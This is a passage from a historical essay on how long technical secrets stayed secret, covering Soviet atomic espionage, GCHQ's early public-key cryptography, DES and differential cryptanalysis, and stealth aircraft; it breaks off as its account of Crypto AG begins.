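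Flerov's inference was correct, but Moscow did not depend on it. A reviewer of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in the New York Review of Books doubted that the letter alone made a difference. Soviet intelligence had learned of the Western research by September 1941, as the sociologists Donald Mackenzie and Graham Spinardi wrote in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). One likely source was John Cairncross, who then worked for a British minister, Lord Hankey. Soviet physicists were also already familiar with the idea of a bomb. In February 1941 Viktor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, had written to the defence commissar to urge military work on atomic energy.

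The Soviet Union therefore learned of the work nearly four years before the United States had a working bomb. Stalin did little with the warning at first. He started a small programme under the physicist Igor Kurchatov in late 1942 or early 1943. The archivists who published one of Kurchatov's letters credit both the spies and the Soviet scientists with persuading Stalin. He made the bomb a national priority only after Hiroshima.

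### A secret with 130,000 workers

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, employed about 130,000 people. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran it from 1942 and divided the work so strictly that most employees did not know what they were making. The physicist Henry Smyth, who headed two divisions, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself. According to the official history, managers relied more on patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers than on threats to keep employees quiet.

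The same history counted more than 1,500 leaks (Federation of American Scientists, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, 2014), about one for every 90 workers. None of the leaks is known to have alerted Germany or Japan. A leak ends a secret only if it reaches a rival who recognises it. A model such as Grimes's counts only the leaks that ended a secret, so its leak rate per insider is a poor measure of how often people talk.

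Press censorship was voluntary and carried no legal penalties. In 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, heavy water, cyclotrons (machines that accelerate atomic particles) or a list of elements that included uranium and thorium, according to Gizmodo. The request gave thousands of journalists a list of subjects that the government considered dangerous.

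Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, singles out a story in the *Cleveland Press* of March 13, 1944. John Raper, a columnist on holiday in New Mexico, had heard about a guarded town called Los Alamos. He printed its name, its rough location, a guess at its population and the name of its director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. He described mechanics who passed half-finished parts to one another so that none of them saw the whole, and reported that people had heard huge explosions. He wrongly suggested that the town was working on chemical weapons or a beam that would stop the engines of German planes. Groves blocked follow-up stories and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

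Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, concludes that the Manhattan Project was lucky. Enough clues had leaked for a determined rival to put them together, and the Soviets did so. According to Wellerstein in History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*, the army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret in Washington before Hiroshima. The public learned of the bomb when the United States used it on August 6, 1945, three weeks after the Trinity test in New Mexico.

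### Fuchs, Hall and the Smyth Report

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee, came to Los Alamos with the British mission and worked on the core of the plutonium bomb. The bomb relied on implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium inward from all sides. Firing one piece of plutonium into another would have failed, because stray neutrons would have started the reaction too early and blown the pieces apart. In June 1945, about two months before the bomb fell on Nagasaki, Fuchs drove to Santa Fe and gave a Soviet courier a full description of it with a detailed diagram. Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist who was 19 when he approached Soviet intelligence in 1944, also passed on information about implosion, so Moscow could check one man's account against the other's. American codebreakers later identified both men through the Venona project. Fuchs went to prison in Britain, but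 Hall was never charged.

Four days after the bombing of Hiroshima, President Truman decided to publish Smyth's official history of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. It covered the routes to uranium and plutonium, including which ones had worked, but said little about the chemistry of plutonium or the design of the implosion bomb. It was meant partly to show the project's scientists what they could safely discuss. But physicists at the University of Pennsylvania used it as a starting point for seminars in which they worked out what Smyth had left out, according to *A tale of openness and secrecy* in Physics Today.

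American officials estimated in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) that disclosing the information needed to negotiate a treaty on atomic energy might save a capable country as much as one year out of five. This may have understated the value of the most useful disclosure, the explosion at Hiroshima. Before August 1945, any government that paid for a bomb risked spending a fortune on something impossible.

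### How much the stolen design helped

Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, received Fuchs's documents in the second half of 1945 and decided to copy the American bomb. Stalin gave the project everything it asked for. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken to make the original. Britain began copying it in 1947 with the help of scientists who had worked on it at Los Alamos, and took five years. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute the slow copying to the need for tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down (reprinted in MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*, 1996).

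Khariton asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. His team had to redo the American calculations and experiments, and had special trouble casting large, uniform blocks of explosive and making them detonate at the same instant. The British staff who had worked at Los Alamos could list the bomb's parts and explain its principle, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not attack. When their explosive castings shrank unevenly, they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

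Early failures at the Livermore laboratory in California give the argument only limited support. The laboratory opened in 1952 and had access to all of Los Alamos's written records, yet its first two bombs failed. One explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the bomb. But Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of core made of uranium hydride, so the failures show the difficulty of a new design more than the difficulty of copying an old one. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that, as far as they could establish, every other country's first test succeeded.

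It is hard to separate know-how from materials in the Soviet case. A country can test a bomb only when it has both a working design and enough plutonium or enriched uranium. If it works on both at once, the time to the first test is

T = max(D, M),

where D is the time needed for the design and M the time needed for the material. Suppose that D is three years and M is four. A spy who cuts D to one year does not bring the test forward by a single day. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, finds that shortages of uranium and ruined heavy industry slowed the Soviets most, which suggests that material was the bottleneck. Fuchs's diagram would then have saved little time by itself. Espionage could still have helped with the material, by telling Kurchatov which methods of production to back. The Smyth Report and Fuchs's information together gave the Soviets the confidence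 to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

Espionage is usually estimated to have saved the Soviet Union a year or two, a figure Burr (2009) takes from Holloway. By that estimate, an equally determined Stalin without spies would have had the bomb in 1950 or 1951. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), a CIA journal article, Michael Dennis judges that missing know-how makes a programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure but does not stop it. France took five years and China about nine, and no country has built its first bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. Missing know-how might slow rivals less when they can copy the product exactly, as with a computer file, than when machinists must learn to cast explosives.

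### Forecasting the end of the monopoly

American officials in 1945 needed to know how long the United States would remain the only country with the bomb. Many gave numerical estimates, which can be checked against the Soviet test of August 29, 1949.

| Forecaster | Made in | Expected Soviet bomb | Years too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck committee | June 1945 | 1948 to 1949 | 0 |
| Groves | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955 | 3 to 6 |
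| Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | 2 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Up to 4 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | 1.4 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 most likely | Almost 4 |

James Franck, a Nobel laureate at the project's Chicago laboratory, led a committee, including Szilard, that urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. The Franck Report predicted that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the committee reasoned that secrecy could not preserve the American monopoly for long because foreign physicists already knew the basic science. The first Soviet test came four years and three weeks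 after Hiroshima.

Groves gave three different forecasts in three months of how long another country would need to build a bomb. In September 1945 he allowed the Soviets three years for the science and five for the industry, or seven to ten at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that a great power would need five to 20 years, depending on effort, and in November he told the Senate that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20. He had a low opinion of Soviet engineers, and he also knew, but could not say in public, that a trust he chaired had bought up uranium abroad. That December, Groves (1945) calculated that the trust's member nations controlled 97 percent of the output of the countries then producing uranium.

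Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets generally expected the Soviets to take longer to build a bomb, and their forecasts were less accurate. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb for a long time to come, and in 1954 he called this a bad guess. Groves was right that uranium and industry would delay the Soviets most, but he underestimated Stalin's willingness to starve the civilian economy, take factories from Eastern Europe and search Central Asia for ore. He also knew more than anyone else about Soviet spying on the project, but seems to have left it out of his estimates. The physicists were more accurate partly because they paid less attention to the industrial problems, so their success is weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks in the table.

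The CIA also focused on uranium. Its analysts had almost no direct information from inside the Soviet Union, so they took the American timetable and adjusted it for the ore that prewar geological surveys had found there. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes a report from an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The whole United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in refining uranium, and the CIA calculated that the shipments could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Analysts concluded that so large a project was impossible with the known ore, when they should have concluded that the Soviets had found more. Soviet miners were already working new deposits in the Urals.

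The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb got worse with more analysis. In 1946 it gave a range of 1950 to 1953, and by 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date. It repeated that date on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet test. A July 1948 estimate put the bomb five years away, about four times the actual wait of 14 months. Groves's November 1945 range was too long by a factor of four to five.

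Many people estimated that the Soviet atomic program needed five years, but they had different reasons, so their agreement made the estimate look more reliable than it was. "Five years" could mean five years to a reactor, a test or a stockpile, and some forecasters gave the same figure in 1945 and again in 1948.

### Five days to the first trace

Stalin wanted to keep his own bomb hidden because he feared that the Americans would speed up their weapons programme if they knew about it. He didn't know that they could detect a test. General Dwight Eisenhower ordered the air force to detect foreign nuclear explosions in September 1947, but its interim network began routine operation only in spring 1949. If Stalin had tested a bomb a year earlier, the United States might well have missed the explosion.

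On September 3, 1949, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on paper filters. This was the detection network's 112th alert, and natural events had caused all the others. More planes gathered samples, the British sent flights north of Scotland, and the US Navy found fission products in rainwater in Alaska and Washington. Meteorologists traced the winds back to the Asian landmass.

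Radiochemists can work out the age of such dust because fission makes many radioactive substances in known proportions, and these decay at different speeds. If two of them start in the ratio R₀ and have decay rates a and b, the ratio after t days is

R = R₀ exp(−(a − b)t), so t = ln(R₀/R) / (a − b).

If the ratio of a substance with a half-life of 13 days to one that hardly decays has fallen to a quarter of its starting value, 26 days have passed. Tracerlab, a private company working for the air force, and Los Alamos analysed the samples separately. The air force dated the explosion to the last days of August and concluded that it came from a plutonium bomb rather than a reactor accident.

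According to Foreign Policy, the CIA's director told Truman on September 9 of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific but was not sure of the cause. Truman announced the Soviet test on September 23. The Soviet government had kept it from American instruments for five days and from the public for 25. Three days before the announcement, CIA analysts who were out of touch with the detection work issued another paper naming mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

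Truman did not say how the Americans knew about the Soviet test. Moscow found out from its spies in the British Embassy. The American public waited much longer for the full story, and in 2008 the CIA still refused to release much of its file on the test.

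## Public-key cryptography and the DES, 1969 to 1997

An atomic bomb takes uranium and factories as well as knowledge, so a rival who understands the physics can still be years behind. Two secrets of the 1970s, by contrast, were almost entirely mathematical. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency that succeeded Bletchley Park, had found a way to send secret messages without first sharing a key. IBM and the NSA knew a powerful method of attacking ciphers. No insider seems to have leaked either secret, but academics worked out both independently.

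### The key-distribution problem

With every cipher then in use, two people exchanging secret messages first had to share a key, and someone had to carry it to them. If every pair of people in a network has its own key, n people need n(n − 1)/2 keys, so ten people need 45 and a thousand need 499,500. The mathematician Clifford Cocks (2008) recalled in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* that demand for secure communications grew rapidly in the 1960s, and that managing the keys took so much labour that GCHQ looked for more efficient methods.

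James Ellis worked at CESG, the part of GCHQ that protected British communications. Like everyone else, he thought it obvious that sender and recipient needed a shared secret, because otherwise an interceptor could read whatever the recipient could. In his 1987 paper *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis credits a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories with changing his mind. The report described a way to protect telephone calls in which the recipient adds noise to the line, drowning out the speaker for anyone tapping it. Because the recipient knows what noise he added, he can subtract it. The system was impractical, but it needed no shared key. Ellis saw that it worked because the recipient took part in hiding the message.

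One night in bed he asked himself whether written messages could work the same way, and within minutes he had proved that they could. He circulated the proof inside GCHQ in January 1970. It uses three enormous tables, M1, M2 and M3, which an enemy may also own:

1. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in M1 and finds x. He sends x to the sender.
2. The sender looks up x and her message p in M2 and finds z. She sends z back.
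3. The recipient looks up z and k in M3 and finds p.

Anyone can compile M3 from the other two tables by working out the x and z that result from each k and p, then writing p in the cell for that z and k. An enemy who intercepts x and z still can't use M3 without k. If M1 is a random list of, say, 10¹⁰⁰ entries, he will never find the k that produced x.

Nobody could build tables of that size. Ellis had proved only that the idea was possible in principle, and he left the search for a practical version to colleagues who knew more number theory. Some of them thought the idea was crazy, and for more than three years nobody succeeded.

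### Cocks's primes and Williamson's powers

Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after abandoning a doctorate in number theory. Within six weeks his mentor, Nick Patterson, described Ellis's problem to him, and Cocks worked out the basis of a solution at home overnight. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he suggests it helped that he didn't realise how many people had already failed.

He needed a calculation that was easy to do and hard to undo, and chose multiplication. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering the primes from their product takes far longer. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT later found the same method in a slightly more general form, which now carries their initials, RSA. With very small primes it works like this:

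1. The recipient picks the primes 3 and 11 and multiplies them to get N = 33. He also picks e = 3, and he publishes N and e.
2. He calculates (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and looks for a number d such that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Since 3 × 7 = 21, d is 7. He keeps d secret.
3. The sender wants to send the number 4. She calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
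4. The recipient calculates 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4.

The method works because the 21st power of any number leaves the same remainder as the number itself when divided by 33. Steps 3 and 4 together raise the message to that power. An interceptor knows 33, 3 and 31. To find d, he also needs the 20, which he can get by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. Factoring is easy for 33 but impractical for the product of two primes hundreds of digits long.

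In Cocks's version, the recipient sends only N, and the sender raises the message to the power N. (With N = 33, the message 4 becomes 31, the remainder when 4³³ is divided by 33.) In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, Cocks (1973) estimated that the users' work grows roughly as the square or cube of log N, while an enemy needs about N^(1/4) steps to factor N. For a 200-digit N, that means about 100 million steps for the users and 10⁵⁰ for the enemy. Mathematicians have since found much faster ways to factor, so users now need longer numbers.

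Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, proposed a different method two months later. It works like a box that takes two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, the recipient adds his own padlock and posts it back, and the sender removes hers and posts it again for the recipient to open. In *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, Williamson (1974) replaced the padlocks with secret powers to which each side raises the message, and these can be applied or removed in any order. The message crosses the line three times, so the method transmits three bits for every bit of message.

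Williamson later found a simpler method, in which the two sides create a shared key instead of sending a message. Suppose both know the numbers 3 and 17. The first side secretly picks 4 and sends the remainder of 3⁴ divided by 17, which is 13. The second secretly picks 7 and sends the remainder of 3⁷, which is 11. The first then calculates 11⁴ and the second 13⁷, and both get a remainder of 4, because both have in effect calculated 3²⁸. An interceptor sees 13 and 11 but needs one of the secret powers to calculate the key. Recovering a power from its remainder, known as the discrete logarithm problem, takes impractically long when the numbers are large and well chosen.

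### Why GCHQ made little use of the idea

GCHQ shared Cocks's discovery with its allies but did not put it into service. The method was meant to make key distribution cheaper, but it would have needed special hardware and still run slowly. Cocks thinks the agency was right at the time to judge it too expensive. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key, enough to encipher about 200 characters. He also admitted that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove his method was secure. By the end of 1977 GCHQ was considering applications, but many people there feared that an enemy could pose as the intended recipient by sending his own public number.

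Cocks did not see how important the idea would become, since hardly anyone outside governments then used cryptography. GCHQ did not deploy the methods, so they left no traces that an enemy could notice, but the agency also gained little from them while it was ahead.

### Diffie and Hellman catch up

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, took up cryptography in the early 1970s. His colleagues told him he was crazy, he recalled to the Computer History Museum (2011), because the NSA had a huge budget and had been working on the subject for decades. Hellman continued because he saw a growing commercial need, but the agency's reputation probably protected its secrets a little by discouraging other people who might have rediscovered them.

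In June 1976 Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a computing conference, but they had no practical way to do it. Ellis wrote in a classified paper that July that the idea was achievable but that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to achieve it. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the NSA's history centre, Diffie and Hellman found a way about a month later. On October 15 the NSA's Andrew Arenth concluded in an internal memo that non-secret encryption was no longer secret. Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* appeared in November, with essentially the same key exchange as Williamson's. The MIT group described RSA in a memo dated April 4, 1977. Cocks learned of it over lunch, from an article in *Scientific American*.

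Ellis's idea was therefore six years and five months ahead of outsiders, and Cocks's method was three years and four months ahead. Williamson's lead is harder to measure. His surviving note on the simple key exchange is dated August 10, 1976, only three months before *New Directions* appeared, though Ellis says Williamson had thought of the exchange much earlier. Counted from Williamson's 1974 paper, which relied on the same mathematical problem, the lead was two years and ten months. Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, claimed that his agency had public-key cryptography a decade before Diffie and Hellman. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin noted in a lecture that Inman gave no evidence, according to the Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*.

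Outsiders also found things that GCHQ had missed. In 1977 Hellman and his student Ralph Merkle published a method based on the knapsack problem, the puzzle of choosing numbers that add up to a given total. The method proved weak, but Ellis acknowledged that nobody in the closed community had anticipated it.

Britain kept its earlier discovery secret for another 20 years. GCHQ released Ellis's history in December 1997, shortly after his death, partly because Cocks was about to give a talk on public-key cryptography and expected awkward questions. By then the method had been public for 21 years. GCHQ did not publish Ellis's two 1970 papers until 2016, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*.

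Part of the story had leaked long before. In a classified memo of September 1982, Ellis described meeting Diffie in a Cheltenham pub, where Diffie asked him how he had invented non-secret encryption. Ellis replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" Academics asked Cocks similar questions for years. These rumours did no harm to British security because they concerned only who had been first, and anyone could read the method in a journal. Diffie later accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

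### The DES and differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM to protect the messages between cash machines and a central computer. The cipher IBM developed became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the American government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. DES scrambles 64 bits at a time under a 56-bit key, in 16 rounds. Each round combines half of the block with part of the key by XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The combined bits then pass through eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four, and DES uses the output to alter the other half of the block. Without the S-boxes, DES would be a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve.

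Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages instead of the messages themselves. The attacker needs a way to make the target machine encrypt messages of his choice. He submits two, a and b, that differ in known positions. The machine XORs the same key bits, k, into both, and they cancel:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The attacker knows the difference between two inputs to an S-box without knowing the key, because the key cancels out. American analysts used the same cancellation to exploit the reused Soviet pads in Venona.

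An S-box then leaks information, because some output differences are more common than others. For any given input difference, the 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs. When two inputs to the first S-box of DES differ by 110100, only eight of the 16 possible output differences occur, and one of these, 0010, occurs for eight of the 32 pairs. An attacker who sees an output difference of 0010 knows that the inputs were among 16 values instead of 64. If he also knows the message bits that went in, only 16 possibilities remain for the six key bits. A few more pairs can narrow these to one.

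The attacker can't see the middle rounds, so he picks a likely path of differences through the cipher. The chance of the whole path is roughly the product of the chances at every S-box that receives a non-zero difference. He has to encrypt enough pairs of plaintexts for the path to occur at least once.

Don Coppersmith was on the IBM team that designed DES. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, disclosed that the team had known of this attack by 1974 and had built the S-boxes to resist it. Several of the rules made likely paths hard to find:

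- Changing a single input bit of an S-box must change two or more of its output bits, so small differences spread.
- No output difference may occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so every S-box on the path cuts its chance to a quarter or less.
- The four output bits of each S-box feed six different S-boxes in the next round.

The best remaining path for an attacker ran through three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. The team arranged the tables to make it as unlikely as they could, which left a chance of

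7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234.

An attacker has to repeat the two-round path six times to cover 12 rounds. The chance that all six repetitions succeed is (35/8192)⁶, about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴, so the attacker needs about that many chosen messages, or more than a thousand terabytes of text. Coppersmith considered the attack infeasible.

After discussions with the NSA, IBM did not publish its design rules because they would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, which worked against many other ciphers, and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries. But the government published DES itself in full, so anyone could examine the S-boxes. A Stanford group that included Hellman and Diffie worked out several of the rules in 1976 without learning what they were for.

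Outsiders also learned within a few years that IBM was hiding something, but they guessed wrongly what it was. At a workshop in September 1977 they complained that the company would not share all its design criteria, and IBM replied that the NSA had asked it not to discuss sensitive information that had emerged in testing. Many people suspected that the agency had planted a secret weakness. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) found no tampering, though it reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), a declassified NSA history records that the agency wanted 48 bits instead of 64 and settled for 56. Trying every 56-bit key takes 1/256 as much work as trying every 64-bit key.

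Differential cryptanalysis became public in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of its ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it, and in 1990 Sean Murphy published the method in an attack on a newer version of FEAL. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, dated July 19, 1990, Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Insiders had kept their lead for about 16 years, and Coppersmith's article confirmed it about 20 years after it began.

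The IBM team's knowledge also had gaps. Shortly before Coppersmith wrote, Mitsuru Matsui had devised linear cryptanalysis, which needs about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis and does not require the attacker to choose it. One of IBM's design rules happened to help against this attack, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, the team had not used the stronger rule that would have helped more.

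### The NSA and the universities

The NSA regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, although the agency acknowledged that they had found it without access to secret material. On April 20, 1977, two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded academic research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over work on cryptography. The NSF's staff had checked nearly two years earlier and been told there was no such directive for research. The staff agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of grant proposals, but not to weigh their effect on security. A congressional committee later found no law, policy or regulation that supported the NSA's claim.

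The RSA memo was 16 days old by the time of the visit. The NSA had reviewed and approved the NSF grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history, his proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers, to warn that articles and talks on cryptography might break the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal, but that if a court disagreed, Hellman himself could be jailed. On October 10, at a symposium at Cornell, Hellman presented the work of his students Merkle and Stephen Pohlig while they stood on stage, because the lawyer had advised that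 a professor would be easier to defend. The government took no action against Hellman or his students. The NSA also had two private inventions placed under patent secrecy orders, which the Patent Office lifted in 1978 after protests.

The NSA argued that foreign governments would learn from the research that their own ciphers were weak and replace them with ones it could not break. It also feared that academics would publish principles on which American cipher machines relied. Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) noted that such machines stay in use for decades and that the NSA was then working on equipment meant to last until 2030.

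Hellman replied that businesses now needed cryptography too. He thought that computers threatened people's privacy and might one day make police-state surveillance possible. He also thought that weak commercial ciphers were themselves a danger to national security. He had tried to stay out of the NSA's way, but its staff would not tell him which topics to avoid. Their difficulty was that a list of forbidden topics would have shown academics where to look. The wartime Office of Censorship had taken that risk with its list for editors.

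In May 1978 the Justice Department weakened the NSA's position by advising that the export rules were unconstitutional to the extent that they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas, though it thought a narrower system of review might be lawful. Inman disagreed and tried to get a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted new controls.

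In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of academics and the NSA's general counsel, which recommended that authors send the agency their papers for comment when they submitted them to journals. The system was voluntary, and authors could ignore the advice. George Davida, who had invented one of the devices that the NSA had tried to keep secret, was the only member to object. By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the system, and the agency had raised concerns about two. It worried that a "blockbuster" might still be published, but the most damaging papers had come out several years earlier. The system lasted about a decade.

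In 1940, Gregory Breit had used a similar voluntary arrangement to stop American publication on fission within weeks. Cryptography in 1982 was also a small field, with a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year. But Breit's colleagues feared a German bomb and largely agreed that secrecy was necessary, while many cryptographers thought secrecy would leave the public unprotected. Inman later said the damage was smaller than he had feared, because foreign users were slow to adopt the new ciphers.

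### Why rediscovery came before any leak

| Capability | Insiders had it | Outsiders matched it | Lead | Insiders' priority became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6.4 years | December 1997 |
| Encryption based on factoring | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years | December 1997 |
| Key exchange based on powers | January 1974 to August 1976 | November 1976 | 0.3 to 2.8 years | December 1997 |
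| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | July 1990 | About 16 years | May 1994 |

Few people knew these secrets, and most had careers that depended on discretion. Coppersmith names ten members of the IBM team. If all ten knew of the attack for 16 years, that is 160 person-years without a known leak. At a leak rate of 1.9 percent per person per year, or about 19 percent a year for the group, a silence that long would still occur one time in 20. The silence is therefore weak evidence that these insiders were unusually discreet.

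Rediscovery was likely because outsiders had the same problem to solve and needed nothing that the insiders controlled. Unlike the builders of a bomb, they did not have to wait for material. The growth of communications led GCHQ to look for cheaper key distribution and led banks and computer companies to want encryption, while academics earned credit by publishing what they found. Cocks and Williamson found their methods two months apart, and several academics found parts of differential cryptanalysis between 1988 and 1990. These clusters suggest that the chance of rediscovery rises sharply once a field has the right tools and a reason to look.

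This may also explain why differential cryptanalysis stayed hidden so much longer than public-key cryptography. Diffie and Hellman had to invent a new kind of cipher, while finding differential cryptanalysis took practice at breaking existing ciphers, which few academics had. DES gave them a public target only in the mid-1970s, and they found the attack 13 years after DES was adopted in 1977.

All these leads are measured against people who published. A foreign intelligence agency could have found the same methods and kept quiet, which would make the true leads shorter. The NSA mathematician Robert Kibler allowed for this in 1979, when he described the NSA's advantage as resting on ideas "known (as we suppose) only to us".

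## Stealth aircraft, rigged cipher machines and company secrets, 1947 to 2020

Diffie and Hellman caught up with GCHQ as soon as they had the right idea, because GCHQ's secret was little more than that idea. By contrast, a Soviet physicist openly published the most useful theory for stealth aircraft, but the United States still had the only aircraft based on it for about thirty years.

### Stealth

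A radar sends out radio waves and listens for the echo. The strength of the echo depends on the target's radar cross-section, σ, a measure of how much of the wave it sends back. The wave spreads out on its way to the target and again on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance R:

echo ∝ σ / R⁴, so the greatest range at which a radar can detect a target ∝ σ^(1/4).

In 1974 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to cut the range at which Soviet radar could detect American aircraft to a tenth. This meant shrinking an aircraft's radar cross-section by a factor of 10,000 (Westwick 2021, *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*). A radar that could detect an ordinary bomber 200 miles away would detect the new one only at 20 miles.

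A stealth aircraft's shape mattered more than its radar-absorbing paint. A tilted flat panel reflects most of the beam away from the radar, but its edges scatter some of the wave in other directions, and the existing theory did not account for this properly. Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked at a Soviet military radar institute, found a correction and published it in Russian in 1962. The US Air Force translated it about nine years later under a programme for Soviet technical literature, and Northrop's designers in particular recognised it as a breakthrough. Ufimtsev had been reading unclassified American papers on the subject.

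The Soviet Union had the same theory but did not build the aircraft. American companies had written computer programs to add up the scattering from a whole aircraft, and the air force and NASA had spent more than a decade developing the computerised flight controls that kept these unstable shapes in the air. Lockheed and Northrop also had to learn to make panels to unprecedented tolerances. Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's secret design office, the Skunk Works, said the Soviets could not have copied his SR-71 spy plane even from its blueprints, because they could not work titanium well enough. He was probably exaggerating, as Soviet shipyards launched a titanium-hulled submarine in 1968.

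The Soviets learned of the American stealth aircraft project from American trade magazines such as *Aviation Week* by 1975, within a year of the first concept studies. The Pentagon raised the project to its highest level of secrecy only in 1976. Lockheed's test aircraft, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977. Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced in 1980 that stealth technology existed, but the air force hid the F-117, the attack aircraft developed from Have Blue, until November 1988, five years after it entered service. Washington did not tell even Britain about it until late 1985.

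After 1980 the Pentagon was protecting the details of stealth technology, and inaccurate leaks helped. In 1986 the Testors company sold a plastic model of an "F-19" stealth fighter that looked nothing like the real aircraft. Westwick found published estimates of the later B-2 bomber's radar cross-section from 5 square metres down to a millionth of a square metre. Detection range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section, so a Soviet analyst who took all the estimates seriously would have had detection ranges that differed by a factor of up to 47.

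Thousands of engineers, machinists, pilots and ground crew must have known that the F-117 existed, along with a few members of Congress, although nobody has published a count. Russia first flew a stealth fighter in 2010 and China in 2011. Secrecy explains only part of this lead of more than 30 years, because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and Russia then had little money for new aircraft.

### Crypto AG

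The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. From June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it in equal shares. In *The intelligence coup of the century*, Miller (2020) reconstructed the operation for the *Washington Post* from internal CIA and BND histories. The operation grew out of a dinner in Washington in 1951, when the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved.

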